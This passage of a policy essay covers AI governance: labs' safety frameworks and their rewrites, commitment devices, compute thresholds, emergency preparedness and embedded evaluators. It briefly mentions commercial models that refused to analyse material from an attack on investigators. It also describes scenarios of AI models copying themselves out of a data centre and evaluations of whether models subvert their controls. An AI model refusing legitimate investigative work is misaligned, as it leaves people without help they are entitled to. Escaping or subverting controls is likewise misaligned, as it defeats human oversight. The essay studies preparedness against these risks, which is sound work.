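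OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred further development of any model whose risk was still rated "critical" after safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during the development of critical models, but lets the company's leaders reject the advice of its internal safety group.

The 2025 revision also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the conditions OpenAI set, it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism.

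Google DeepMind promised less from the start. Under its first framework, in May 2024, a response plan might include pausing development or deployment until safeguards were ready. In February 2025, the company added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In the third version, in September 2025, it extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

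At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all three companies had joined others in a simpler pledge, which made no exception for rivals' actions. They would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

### OpenAI's rule under test

The hardest test of OpenAI's framework was GPT-6 Astra, a model the company eventually rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that rating (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026) and slowed the model's development (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and put its largest training run on hold (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).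 New monitoring for its most capable models increased their computing needs by about 20%.

The rule therefore held, at least for a few weeks, even though following it required a real sacrifice. But on 18 August, eleven days after the first announcement, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. It said that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds and that most of the text dated from 2023 (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). The company confirmed the critical rating on 1 September.

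A promise also needs staff to carry it out. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Whether the revisions reflect learning or temptation

Anthropic (2026) defends its February rewrite mainly as a response to experience. Its thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. One company may also be unable to build some of the safeguards for later levels. In a report, RAND judged that security against the most capable states is not currently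 possible and will probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's other main argument is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive said unilateral commitments make no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor).

Critics reply that a promise is most useful when it is inconvenient to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has given up hard commitments and will now rely on arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. He still prefers that Anthropic change its policy openly rather than quietly break a promise later.

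The ambiguous tests are a stronger defence than the competition. Nobody could know in 2023 how biology tests would turn out, and a rule based on a poor test deserves revision. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made its promise. It can fairly say that it had hoped governments and other companies would follow, and then learned that federal regulation was moving slowly. Still, a company that gives up a pause because its rivals won't pause is acting like the regulator in the game above. Giving up the pause may be its best choice at that moment, but if every company expects the others to do the same, none of them pauses.

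Anthropic has also delayed training when no rule required it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced it had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This shows that a company's judgement can sometimes lead it to slow down without a binding promise. But a rival deciding whether to slow down as well can't count on Anthropic doing the same next time.

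### Ways to make a promise harder to break

*Outside enforcement* gives someone else the power to insist that a commitment be kept. In the 1980s, countries with high inflation, such as Italy, tied their currencies to Germany's through the European Monetary System. Giavazzi and Pagano (1988), in *The advantage of tying one's hands*, examined why they would want to. The usual explanation was that membership made their promises of low inflation more believable. Italy stayed in the arrangement for 13 years but left in September 1992, when investors sold the lira in huge amounts.

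AI companies have begun to accept some outside enforcement. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to meet Californian and European requirements, although its practices that go beyond the law remain voluntary (OpenAI, 2026). Under SB 53, California can punish a company for breaking its published framework, but not for replacing it with a weaker one, as long as the company publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. A waiting period of, say, six months before a weaker version takes effect would make it harder to rewrite a rule during an emergency.

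Automatic execution removes the moment when someone could be tempted to break a commitment. In March 2020, for example, software halted the American stock market four times, as the rules required. An AI company could similarly use software that blocks a large training run until it has recorded that the safeguards passed their tests. The company's managers could still change the software, so an outside evaluator would need to hold one of the keys required to change it.

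A company can make its promise expensive to break by putting money at stake. For example, it might deposit $5 billion with an independent trustee and forfeit the money if it trained a model without the promised safeguards. The buyers of the World Bank's pandemic bonds could not refuse to pay, because they had handed over their money years earlier. But a company may still break its promise if it expects to gain more than it would forfeit, as it may with the fines in the AI Kill Switch Act.

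*Publicity* is easier to arrange. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as the outside researchers it pays to look for them. It met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). But Anthropic chooses these goals itself and doesn't treat them as hard commitments. Publicity also works only if an audience will punish failure. Investors, at least, did not punish caution in November, when Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the six-week delay. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one day's share price and the same announcement contained other news.

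The more effective these devices are, the less willing people may be to use them. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) identify the cost of breaking a commitment as a key reason governments avoid strong ones.

### Why an escape clause can make a rule last longer

The economist Susanne Lohmann studied how a government can make a firm promise and still respond to a crisis. In her model, the government appoints a central banker who cares more about keeping inflation low than the government does, but it can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. The penalty deters it in ordinary times. After an extreme shock the government would accept the penalty, so the banker relaxes policy to avoid being overruled. Average inflation stays lower than it would without the banker, and the economy avoids the worst damage that a rigid policy would do.

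The same idea works in the AI game. Suppose the regulator loses the equivalent of $5 billion if it spares a model from shutdown. Sparing the model saves only $4 billion compared with switching it off, so the regulator now enforces the rule. The company expects this and builds the safeguards.

Suppose that a company's safeguards are unfinished when a pandemic begins, and that hospitals depend on its model so heavily that switching it off would cost $50 billion. Letting it run saves $44 billion, well above the price of $5 billion, so the regulator uses the escape clause once and the rule survives. Without the clause, officials would probably ignore the rule or ask legislators to repeal it, and companies would have less reason to believe that the next rule would be enforced.

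The penalty for breaking a commitment doesn't have to be financial. In a later article, Lohmann attributes the strength of such commitments to *audience costs*, the punishment politicians expect from people who notice a broken promise. A regulator might have to publish an explanation, face a vote in the legislature within a week and undergo an independent inquiry. OpenAI's clause about rivals carries a penalty of this kind because it requires a public admission, but the penalty is small and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the other conditions.

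A fixed price for waiving the rule can fail if many companies expect a waiver. If five companies skip their safeguards, switching off all five models would cost $50 billion, while letting them run would cause $30 billion in expected harm. The regulator saves $20 billion by giving way, so it pays the $5 billion once and spares all five. Each company therefore has a good reason to skip its safeguards if it expects the others to do so. If the regulator has to pay $5 billion for each model, sparing all five costs $25 billion, more than it would save, so it enforces the rule.

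## The risk of fixing the wrong rules too early

Regulators who prepare for a takeoff write rules before they have seen the danger, when they know less about it than they will later. A rule that doesn't suit the danger can still bind officials during the crisis, and the harder it is to break, the more harm it can do. Critics of advance preparation conclude that governments should wait until they understand more.

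### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the value of waiting while studying damage to nature. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wilderness when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if left alone. A government that waits can still build later, but it can't restore the land once it has built. Claude Henry developed the same idea that year.

The extra value of keeping the choice open is called *quasi-option value*. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is hard to undo and the decision-maker will learn more in time to use it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares it with the value a company gains by delaying an investment it couldn't reverse.

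Suppose a government expects a dangerous AI incident but doesn't know what kind. There is a 70% chance that a limit on training would prevent it, and a 30% chance that only a limit on the use of finished models would. Either rule costs $1 billion, and the incident does $10 billion of damage if nothing stops it. The government can pass the training limit in the first period, but then it can't change the rule in time. Or it can wait for the second period, when the first signs of danger show which rule is right. Passing an emergency law then takes 13 days, as it did in 2008, and the incident does $1 billion of damage in the meantime.

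| Expected loss | One-week window | Three-month window |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 0.7 × $1 billion + 0.3 × $11 billion = $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Wait | $10 billion | $1 billion + $1 billion = $2 billion |

Committing to a rule in advance is better if the window is a week long, because a government that waits learns which rule it needs but can't pass it in time. If the window is three months long, waiting is better.

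In the three-month window, a government that waited but ignored what it learned would still choose the training limit and lose $4.7 billion on average. Using the information reduces this loss to $2 billion, so the quasi-option value is $2.7 billion, compared with zero in the one-week window. But the delay itself costs $0.7 billion on average, because there is a 70% chance that an early training limit would have prevented $1 billion of damage. The net gain from waiting three months is therefore $2 billion.

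These invented figures illustrate how sure a government should be before it fixes a rule early. If it would have three months to deliberate during a takeoff, it should commit now only if it is more than 90% sure the rule is right. That threshold falls to 10% if it would have only one week.

### How computing-power thresholds aged

Computing-power thresholds are an example of rules that regulators wrote early. They count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, recommends estimating this count as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of *tokens* (pieces of text) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A company can make this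 estimate before training starts, long before anyone can test what the model can do.

| | US Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²⁵ operations |
| What it triggers | Reports to the government | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
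| Agreed | October 2023 | December 2023 |
| Position in September 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 | In force and unchanged |

More efficient training made both thresholds less effective. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. At that rate, a developer could match it a year later with about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, below the European threshold. Developers can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this typically takes less than 1% of the original computation.

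At the same time, the largest training runs were growing about 4.5-fold a year, so many more models passed the threshold. Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, and GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lowering the threshold would cover more of the efficient models but overwhelm these staff, while raising it would let more capable models escape scrutiny.

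Companies also began to use much more computation when running a model. A model can reason for longer, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, without any additional training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it uses enough computation at run time. Neither threshold counts run-time computation. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that many of these techniques stop helping past some point, which limits the problem. It suggests keeping the 10²⁶ threshold and adding a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from heavy computation at run time.

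The American threshold, by contrast, disappeared because President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than 15 months after President Biden had signed it. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts only two models above 10²⁶ operations, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and both came out after the revocation. In 2026 a new order created a category of "covered frontier models" for voluntary national security oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. California's SB 53 uses the revoked order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model.

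Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission told governments in 2025 that it planned an update. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to one, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

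The outdated European threshold does limited damage because crossing it only triggers closer scrutiny. A ban on every model above 10²⁵ would have done much more. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had recommended using computing power only to trigger scrutiny, since it is a very imperfect measure of risk.

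The Act also gave the Commission powers that it could not have obtained quickly. From 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission could demand access to the most capable models. If the EU had started legislating only after the break-in and moved at the same pace, the law would have entered into force in late 2029.

### How an early rule gains defenders

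A rule can outlive its purpose because some people benefit from it. In 1954 the US Congress began to subsidise wool, partly because the armed forces needed it for uniforms. Wool came off the list of strategic materials in 1960, but Congress didn't vote to end the payments until 1993, and it revived support for wool in 2002. Each sheep farmer had a lot to lose, while the cost to each taxpayer was tiny, so the farmers lobbied much harder.

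An AI rule could attract similar support. A company that has spent $50 million to meet a requirement may want the requirement kept, especially if a smaller rival can't afford to comply. An agency that has hired specialists to enforce the rule may lose budget and staff if legislators replace the rule. A government may defend a threshold that exempts its country's companies.

Similar interests can also push for a change. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher European threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Epoch AI estimates the two largest models of the French company Mistral at 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would exempt both. Erben and colleagues recommended the same threshold, but to concentrate scarce staff on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The change may be sensible even though some of its supporters would benefit from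 it.

Biden's executive order on AI shows that early rules don't always gain defenders. It mainly asked companies for reports, which gave them no benefit worth defending, and a president could revoke it alone. The AI Act is much harder to change, and its 2026 amendment mostly postponed requirements. Standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025, so legislators delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (European Parliament Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025). Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real.

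### Decisions that could last for centuries

An outdated threshold might survive for a decade or two, but some decisions made during a takeoff could last far longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, including who controls superintelligence, who owns resources beyond Earth and what rights digital beings have.

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals for millions of years. Human institutions change partly because their members die, change their minds or lose power. An AI system that enforces a rule could be copied exactly, and other systems could check the copies against the original. They assume that whoever sets the goals has enough power to stop anyone who wants to change them, so their argument applies to a decision about who rules but hardly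 at all to a number in a reporting law.

The main reply is that refusing to write rules doesn't keep these choices open, because whoever acts first will make them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a useful precedent, since governments agreed on it more than two years before anyone walked on the Moon. It forbids countries to claim territory there, and none has done so. But the treaty does not clearly settle who may own minerals from space, and in 2015 the United States passed a law letting its companies own what they extract.

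Timing also affects who will agree to a rule. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power are feasible only before an intelligence explosion. While nobody knows which country or company will lead, each has a reason to accept limits on the leader. Once one of them is ahead, it will have much less reason to accept those limits.

Quasi-option value can therefore count in favour of an early rule. In Arrow and Fisher's example, the wilderness stays intact only if something prevents people from building on it. A rule that no company or government may use AI to seize permanent control would likewise protect later choices. Governments have much more reason to wait before adopting a rule that permanently divides up the resources of space, because it would close off later choices.

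### What it costs to keep a rule open to change

Governments can write rules early and make them easier to correct. Suppose the government in the two-period example passes the training limit now but can replace it if it proves wrong. In a three-month window, the expected loss falls from $4 billion to $1.6 billion. In a one-week window, it stays at $4 billion because the government has no time to replace the limit.

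But companies may also persuade the government to drop a replaceable rule before the danger arrives, which would leave the government no better off than if it had waited. If both window lengths are equally likely, the replaceable rule is better than a permanent one only while the chance of its being dropped this way is below about 38%. AI companies have rewritten their own safety policies often enough to make that chance worth worrying about.

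An *expiry date* ends a rule unless legislators renew it. It doesn't slow the response while the rule is in force, but it weakens the rule's credibility, because a company may put off expensive safeguards in the hope that the rule will lapse. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and it didn't renew the ban when it expired in 2004. Legislators may also renew too readily. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring surveillance powers in the Patriot Act permanent. An AI rule with a two-year limit could expire in the middle of a takeoff, before legislators who need three years to pass a new law have replaced it.

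With a *scheduled review*, the rule stays in force while officials reconsider it. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the European threshold twice a year. The compute used in the largest training runs roughly doubles in six months, so officials would have to allow for that growth in setting the threshold. Companies might time their training runs around the reviews or reveal information selectively to influence the result. A formula could update the threshold without a meeting, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run, which would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if that run were Grok-3's. But the formula would ignore efficiency gains, and the leading company could move the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

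Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert body that can reassess the threshold at any time. It could respond to a breakthrough faster than a fixed schedule allows, but companies would find its decisions harder to predict. The Commission's experience suggests that a duty to act "when necessary" is easy to put off. With a fixed date, the Commission would at least have to explain why it had left the threshold unchanged.

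Governments can also start with a reversible first step, such as requiring companies to report what they are training, before they restrict training. *Information and the concept of option value* finds that some of Arrow, Fisher and Henry's conclusions about option value change when a developer can build a little instead of choosing between everything and nothing. The reports can also give governments information that they wouldn't get by waiting. But reports don't stop anything, and a government that still needs to pass the restriction will be too late in a one-week window. Companies may also doubt that the restriction will ever follow.

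A *temporary pause* is faster. The rule only requires certain work to stop for, say, 14 days when a trigger is met, and officials then decide what happens next. In the two-period example, a pause that halted the danger would extend a one-week window to three weeks, long enough to pass an emergency law that takes 13 days. If the pause cost $0.5 billion, the expected loss would be about $2.5 billion, compared with $4 billion for committing to the training limit now.

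The pause works only on systems the company still controls, so it would not help against copies that have already escaped. Its credibility depends on what happens on day 14. If work always resumes on schedule, companies can wait out the pause. If officials keep extending it, as presidents have done with emergency powers, it becomes a ban that no legislature debated. A rule could require officials to publish new evidence for each extension, but this would make it harder to keep a dangerous system paused when the evidence is slow to arrive.

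## Preparing abilities instead of decisions

A government can build the abilities that any rule would require before it knows which rule it will need. Whether it limits training, pauses a model or disconnects a data centre, it will need people who can notice the danger, identify the machines involved and reach whoever controls them.

### Where each ability saves time

| Ability | Part of the response it shortens | How |
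|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detecting | The first usable sign comes earlier |
| Contacts on duty day and night | Detecting and executing | Warnings and orders reach someone who can act |
| Trained investigators | Attributing and verifying | They recognise an AI incident and know what to check |
| A record of where large AI systems run | Attributing, executing and verifying | Officials know whom to call and where to look for copies |
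| Backup services | Deciding | A shutdown does less harm, so officials need less certainty |
| Hardened infrastructure | None, but it lengthens the window | An escaped system takes longer to do serious harm |

In the earlier example of a model copying itself to another firm's data centre, everything apart from deciding and authorising took 24 hours, so a one-day window left officials no time to decide. Suppose better monitoring cuts detection from 4 hours to 1, on-call investigators confirm the copies in 4 hours instead of 10, a contact on duty disconnects them in 2 instead of 6, and a good record of connected machines cuts the final check from 4 hours to 1. The work then takes 8 hours, leaving officials 16 hours to hear evidence and objections. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate how abilities prepared in advance can give officials time for deliberation that a prepared decision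 would skip.

Investigators matter because, as *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out, the first signs of an AI emergency would often resemble an ordinary outage or security failure. After the outages of November 2026, for example, investigators had to look for a common cause before anyone could rule out an attack.

Backup services let officials order a shutdown when they are less sure of the danger. In the earlier calculation, a shutdown that cost $200 million and could prevent $1.2 billion of harm made sense only if the chance of danger was above 16.7%. If hospitals and other users can switch to a backup and the shutdown costs only $20 million, the threshold falls to 1.7%. A single alarm, which has a 9% chance of being real, would then justify a shutdown. Gruetzemacher calls for emergency supplies for the same reason, to make much larger shutdowns bearable.

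Hardening can use physical barriers that software can't get around. For example, Gruetzemacher suggests that power stations keep a manual shut-off that nobody can bypass over a network. This would give people time to decide, much as missile submarines let a president wait, because the danger arrives just as fast but does less damage in the first hours.

### What the main proposals would build

Most proposals start with detection, because governments learn about dangerous models mainly from the companies that build them. An early proposal, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), describes a hypothetical company whose new model speeds up its AI research tenfold. A few employees are worried, but they don't know which official to tell. The paper proposes that the US government regularly interview employees at AI companies, staff a hotline with people who can recognise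 an AI emergency, and place resident inspectors in the companies, as nuclear regulators do in power plants. It also proposes a permanent emergency unit to forecast dangerous abilities and alert national security advisers.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments and companies disagreed about which signs of a loss of control to look for. Detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and nobody had set a clear threshold for starting an emergency response. The report recommends that governments track computing power and consider compulsory incident reports, and that companies practise their escalation procedures and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before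 anyone notices, which is a good reason to spend on detection first.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), focuses on how the US government can change its rules quickly. It argues that early rules have to rely on projections, but that a government that waits for full evidence may act too late, because safeguards take time to develop. CNAS therefore wants officials to work out now how they would make testing and information sharing compulsory if voluntary cooperation fails. It also recommends contingency plans for particular AI risks and regular reports to Congress. Legislators who have followed the subject for a year should need less explanation in an emergency. A single agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would lead on AI risks, to avoid the confusion over responsibility that hampered the American pandemic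 exercises of 2019.

Chatham House applies the same idea to international agreements. Diplomats would draft an agreement in calm conditions, settling its scope, main duties and wording. They would divide it into modules so that governments could pick the ones that fit the crisis. Existing bodies would enforce it. Chatham House's example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of greenhouse gases used in refrigerators. The United States had led work on a full draft years earlier, so governments could move fairly quickly once they were willing.

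The example also shows that a draft can't be relied on to make governments willing to act. The amendment took effect only in 2019, though an AI crisis might create the will much faster.

Some of Chatham House's other tools need no treaty. Allied countries' AI safety institutes could form joint rapid-response teams, and leaders could establish direct lines like the one set up between Moscow and Washington after the Cuban missile crisis. Governments can also extend existing systems, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) treats China's emergency management system, which dates from the early 2000s, as one to build on.

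### Experts in reserve

Governments and charities will rarely pay a full team of experts to wait for a crisis, and few good experts would want the job. In *Case for emergency response teams*, Kulveit and Leech (2022) proposed a reserve instead, based on their experience running a research group during the COVID-19 pandemic. Between 30 and 50 people with ordinary jobs would each promise a greater than 90% chance of being able to switch to emergency work at two days' notice. They would train together for one or two weeks a year. A dormant organisation would already have a bank account, legal status and managers on call, and one permanent employee would watch for the risk to reach a clearly specified level.

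If 40 reservists each keep a promise to turn up 90% of the time, about 36 will come when called. Assembling them in two days is quick compared with the years it takes to set up a new agency, but too slow for an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, which lasted about two days. Such a team is better suited to the weeks after an incident begins, when officials need forecasts, data and advice.

The *Sentinel funding memo* describes a later project, Sentinel, that pairs a response team with forecasters who decide when to alert it. The forecasters would keep working during an emergency to give the team updated estimates of the danger.

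### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began embedding outside evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, and the company can't veto their reports. Anthropic can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

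The main reason for evaluators to work inside an AI company is timing. Outside evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator can also see how staff respond to alerts, and might have connected what one OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 with the alerts in July.

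METR has already used its access to study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, one of the most important unknowns in takeoff forecasts. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence and describe some of it in general terms. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations even with full access, so a government would have trouble using it as a trigger.

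OpenAI's evaluators have narrower tasks. Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, within agreed limits on access (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of partners but objects that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September.

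A six-week pilot is not yet a standing ability, because the danger may appear after the pilot ends. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

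Evaluators also need someone who will act on what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on development decisions. A published report can influence the next model, but an evaluator who discovers an escape at night needs the phone number of someone who will answer and has the power to stop the system.

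### MacAskill's plan for a one-month convention

Governments can also agree in advance on how they will make a decision, without settling what they will decide. William MacAskill has sketched such a process for the start of an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. A panel of leading experts would use technical tests, investment figures and economic data to decide whether the explosion had started. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one possible marker, which is when AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers.

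Under the plan, the United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month and holding an international convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did nothing aggressive, such as stealing model weights. The delegates would draft treaties on almost everything else: limits on further AI development, access to superintelligence, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and ways to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. They could also take up problems that nobody had foreseen.

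MacAskill argues for waiting until then because delegates would have clearer evidence and better AI advice. The pause would also come when an extra month is most valuable, and would turn a gradual change into a visible event that politicians and the public could respond to. He believes the United States could pause without losing its lead if that lead was longer than a month.

The plan suits only a takeoff of moderate speed. MacAskill accepts that a convention would start too late in a takeoff lasting days or weeks, which he thinks is very unlikely, and that ordinary politics might cope with a very slow one. The leading country might also refuse to pause, although he argues that pausing would make rivals less likely to steal its models or attack it.

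A month is a short time to write treaties on so many subjects, given that the EU needed more than three years for the AI Act. MacAskill answers that people usually do most of the work on a new constitution well before the constitutional convention. His plan therefore depends on the kind of drafts that Chatham House wants diplomats to prepare. If those drafts don't exist, delegates might make the best use of the month by agreeing on a longer pause.

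### What people can't leave to later AI systems

If much better AI is coming, people could leave some preparation to it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this makes sense for drug discovery, where AI may soon make searches much faster than they are today. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late.

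They think other problems will arrive before there is a trustworthy superintelligence to help. These could include new weapons, AI takeover, AI that distorts public debate, and a small group using AI to seize a country. If such a group succeeded with moderately capable AI, it would also control the more capable systems that came later, so nobody else could use those systems to undo the coup.

Other opportunities will close, including power-sharing deals. Before the race is decided, China and the United States might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons and the use of space, and those norms may last. There is also some preparation that AI can't speed up, because people need years to learn a subject and politicians serve fixed terms.

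MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend helping officials to use AI before they need it. Purchasing and confidentiality rules often prevent civil servants in sensitive jobs from using the best models. Governments could change those rules, arrange secure access and train staff now. Hugging Face's investigators learned the value of preparing when commercial models refused to analyse material from the attack. Governments would be wise to have models from at least two developers, since they could hardly trust a model's advice about its own escape.

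### Warnings and the policies that are ready for them

*Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a frightening incident, which many people expect to make governments act, helps only if people are ready to respond well. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The possibility alone might have led governments to ban the riskiest virus experiments, but by August 2025 such research continued largely unrestricted worldwide.

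After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks. Some officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. The example supports the claim that crises favour existing plans, but it should also worry planners, since leaders may adopt a plan because it is ready, even when it has little to do with the crisis.

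The 2008 bank rescue was a better match because Treasury staff had sketched their plan for a banking crisis. The response to the Hugging Face break-in has been less impressive. Four months later, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee, and it might not have covered the break-in anyway. So a proposal needs a finished text, supporters, and a good fit with the event. Nobody can be sure of the fit beforehand, which is an argument for drafting several narrow proposals instead of one large one.

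### Vaccines for a virus nobody had seen

COVID-19 vaccine development was a real-world test of preparing abilities. A *vaccine platform* is a method of making vaccines that stays much the same from one disease to the next. With messenger RNA vaccines, developers mainly replace the genetic instructions for one virus's protein with those for another. Researchers had already learned from MERS, a related coronavirus, how to keep its surface protein in the shape that produces the best immune response, so they could design a COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the new virus's genome.

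| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Scientists in China publish the genome | 0 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 27 July | Large trials of the Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines begin | 198 |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech report that their vaccine works | 303 |
| 2 December | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 326 |

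Vaccines had usually taken years, so 326 days was very fast. But 261 of those days came after the first injection, mostly because researchers had to test the vaccines for safety and wait to see who fell ill. The platform saved much more time on design and manufacturing than on testing.

The *100 Days Mission*, which the vaccine coalition CEPI proposed in 2021 and the G7 countries backed, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. This would require partly tested vaccines for each major family of viruses, and trial sites and factories on standby. In a 2024 modelling study, Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated that meeting the target for COVID-19 would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths. Nobody has yet met the target in a real pandemic.

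The earlier work helped without anyone having to predict this particular virus. But coronaviruses had already caused two dangerous outbreaks, so another one wasn't a complete surprise. AI planners have less experience to draw on, so they should probably start with abilities that don't depend on how a model behaves, such as isolating a data centre or keeping records that the model can't alter.

### How abilities fail

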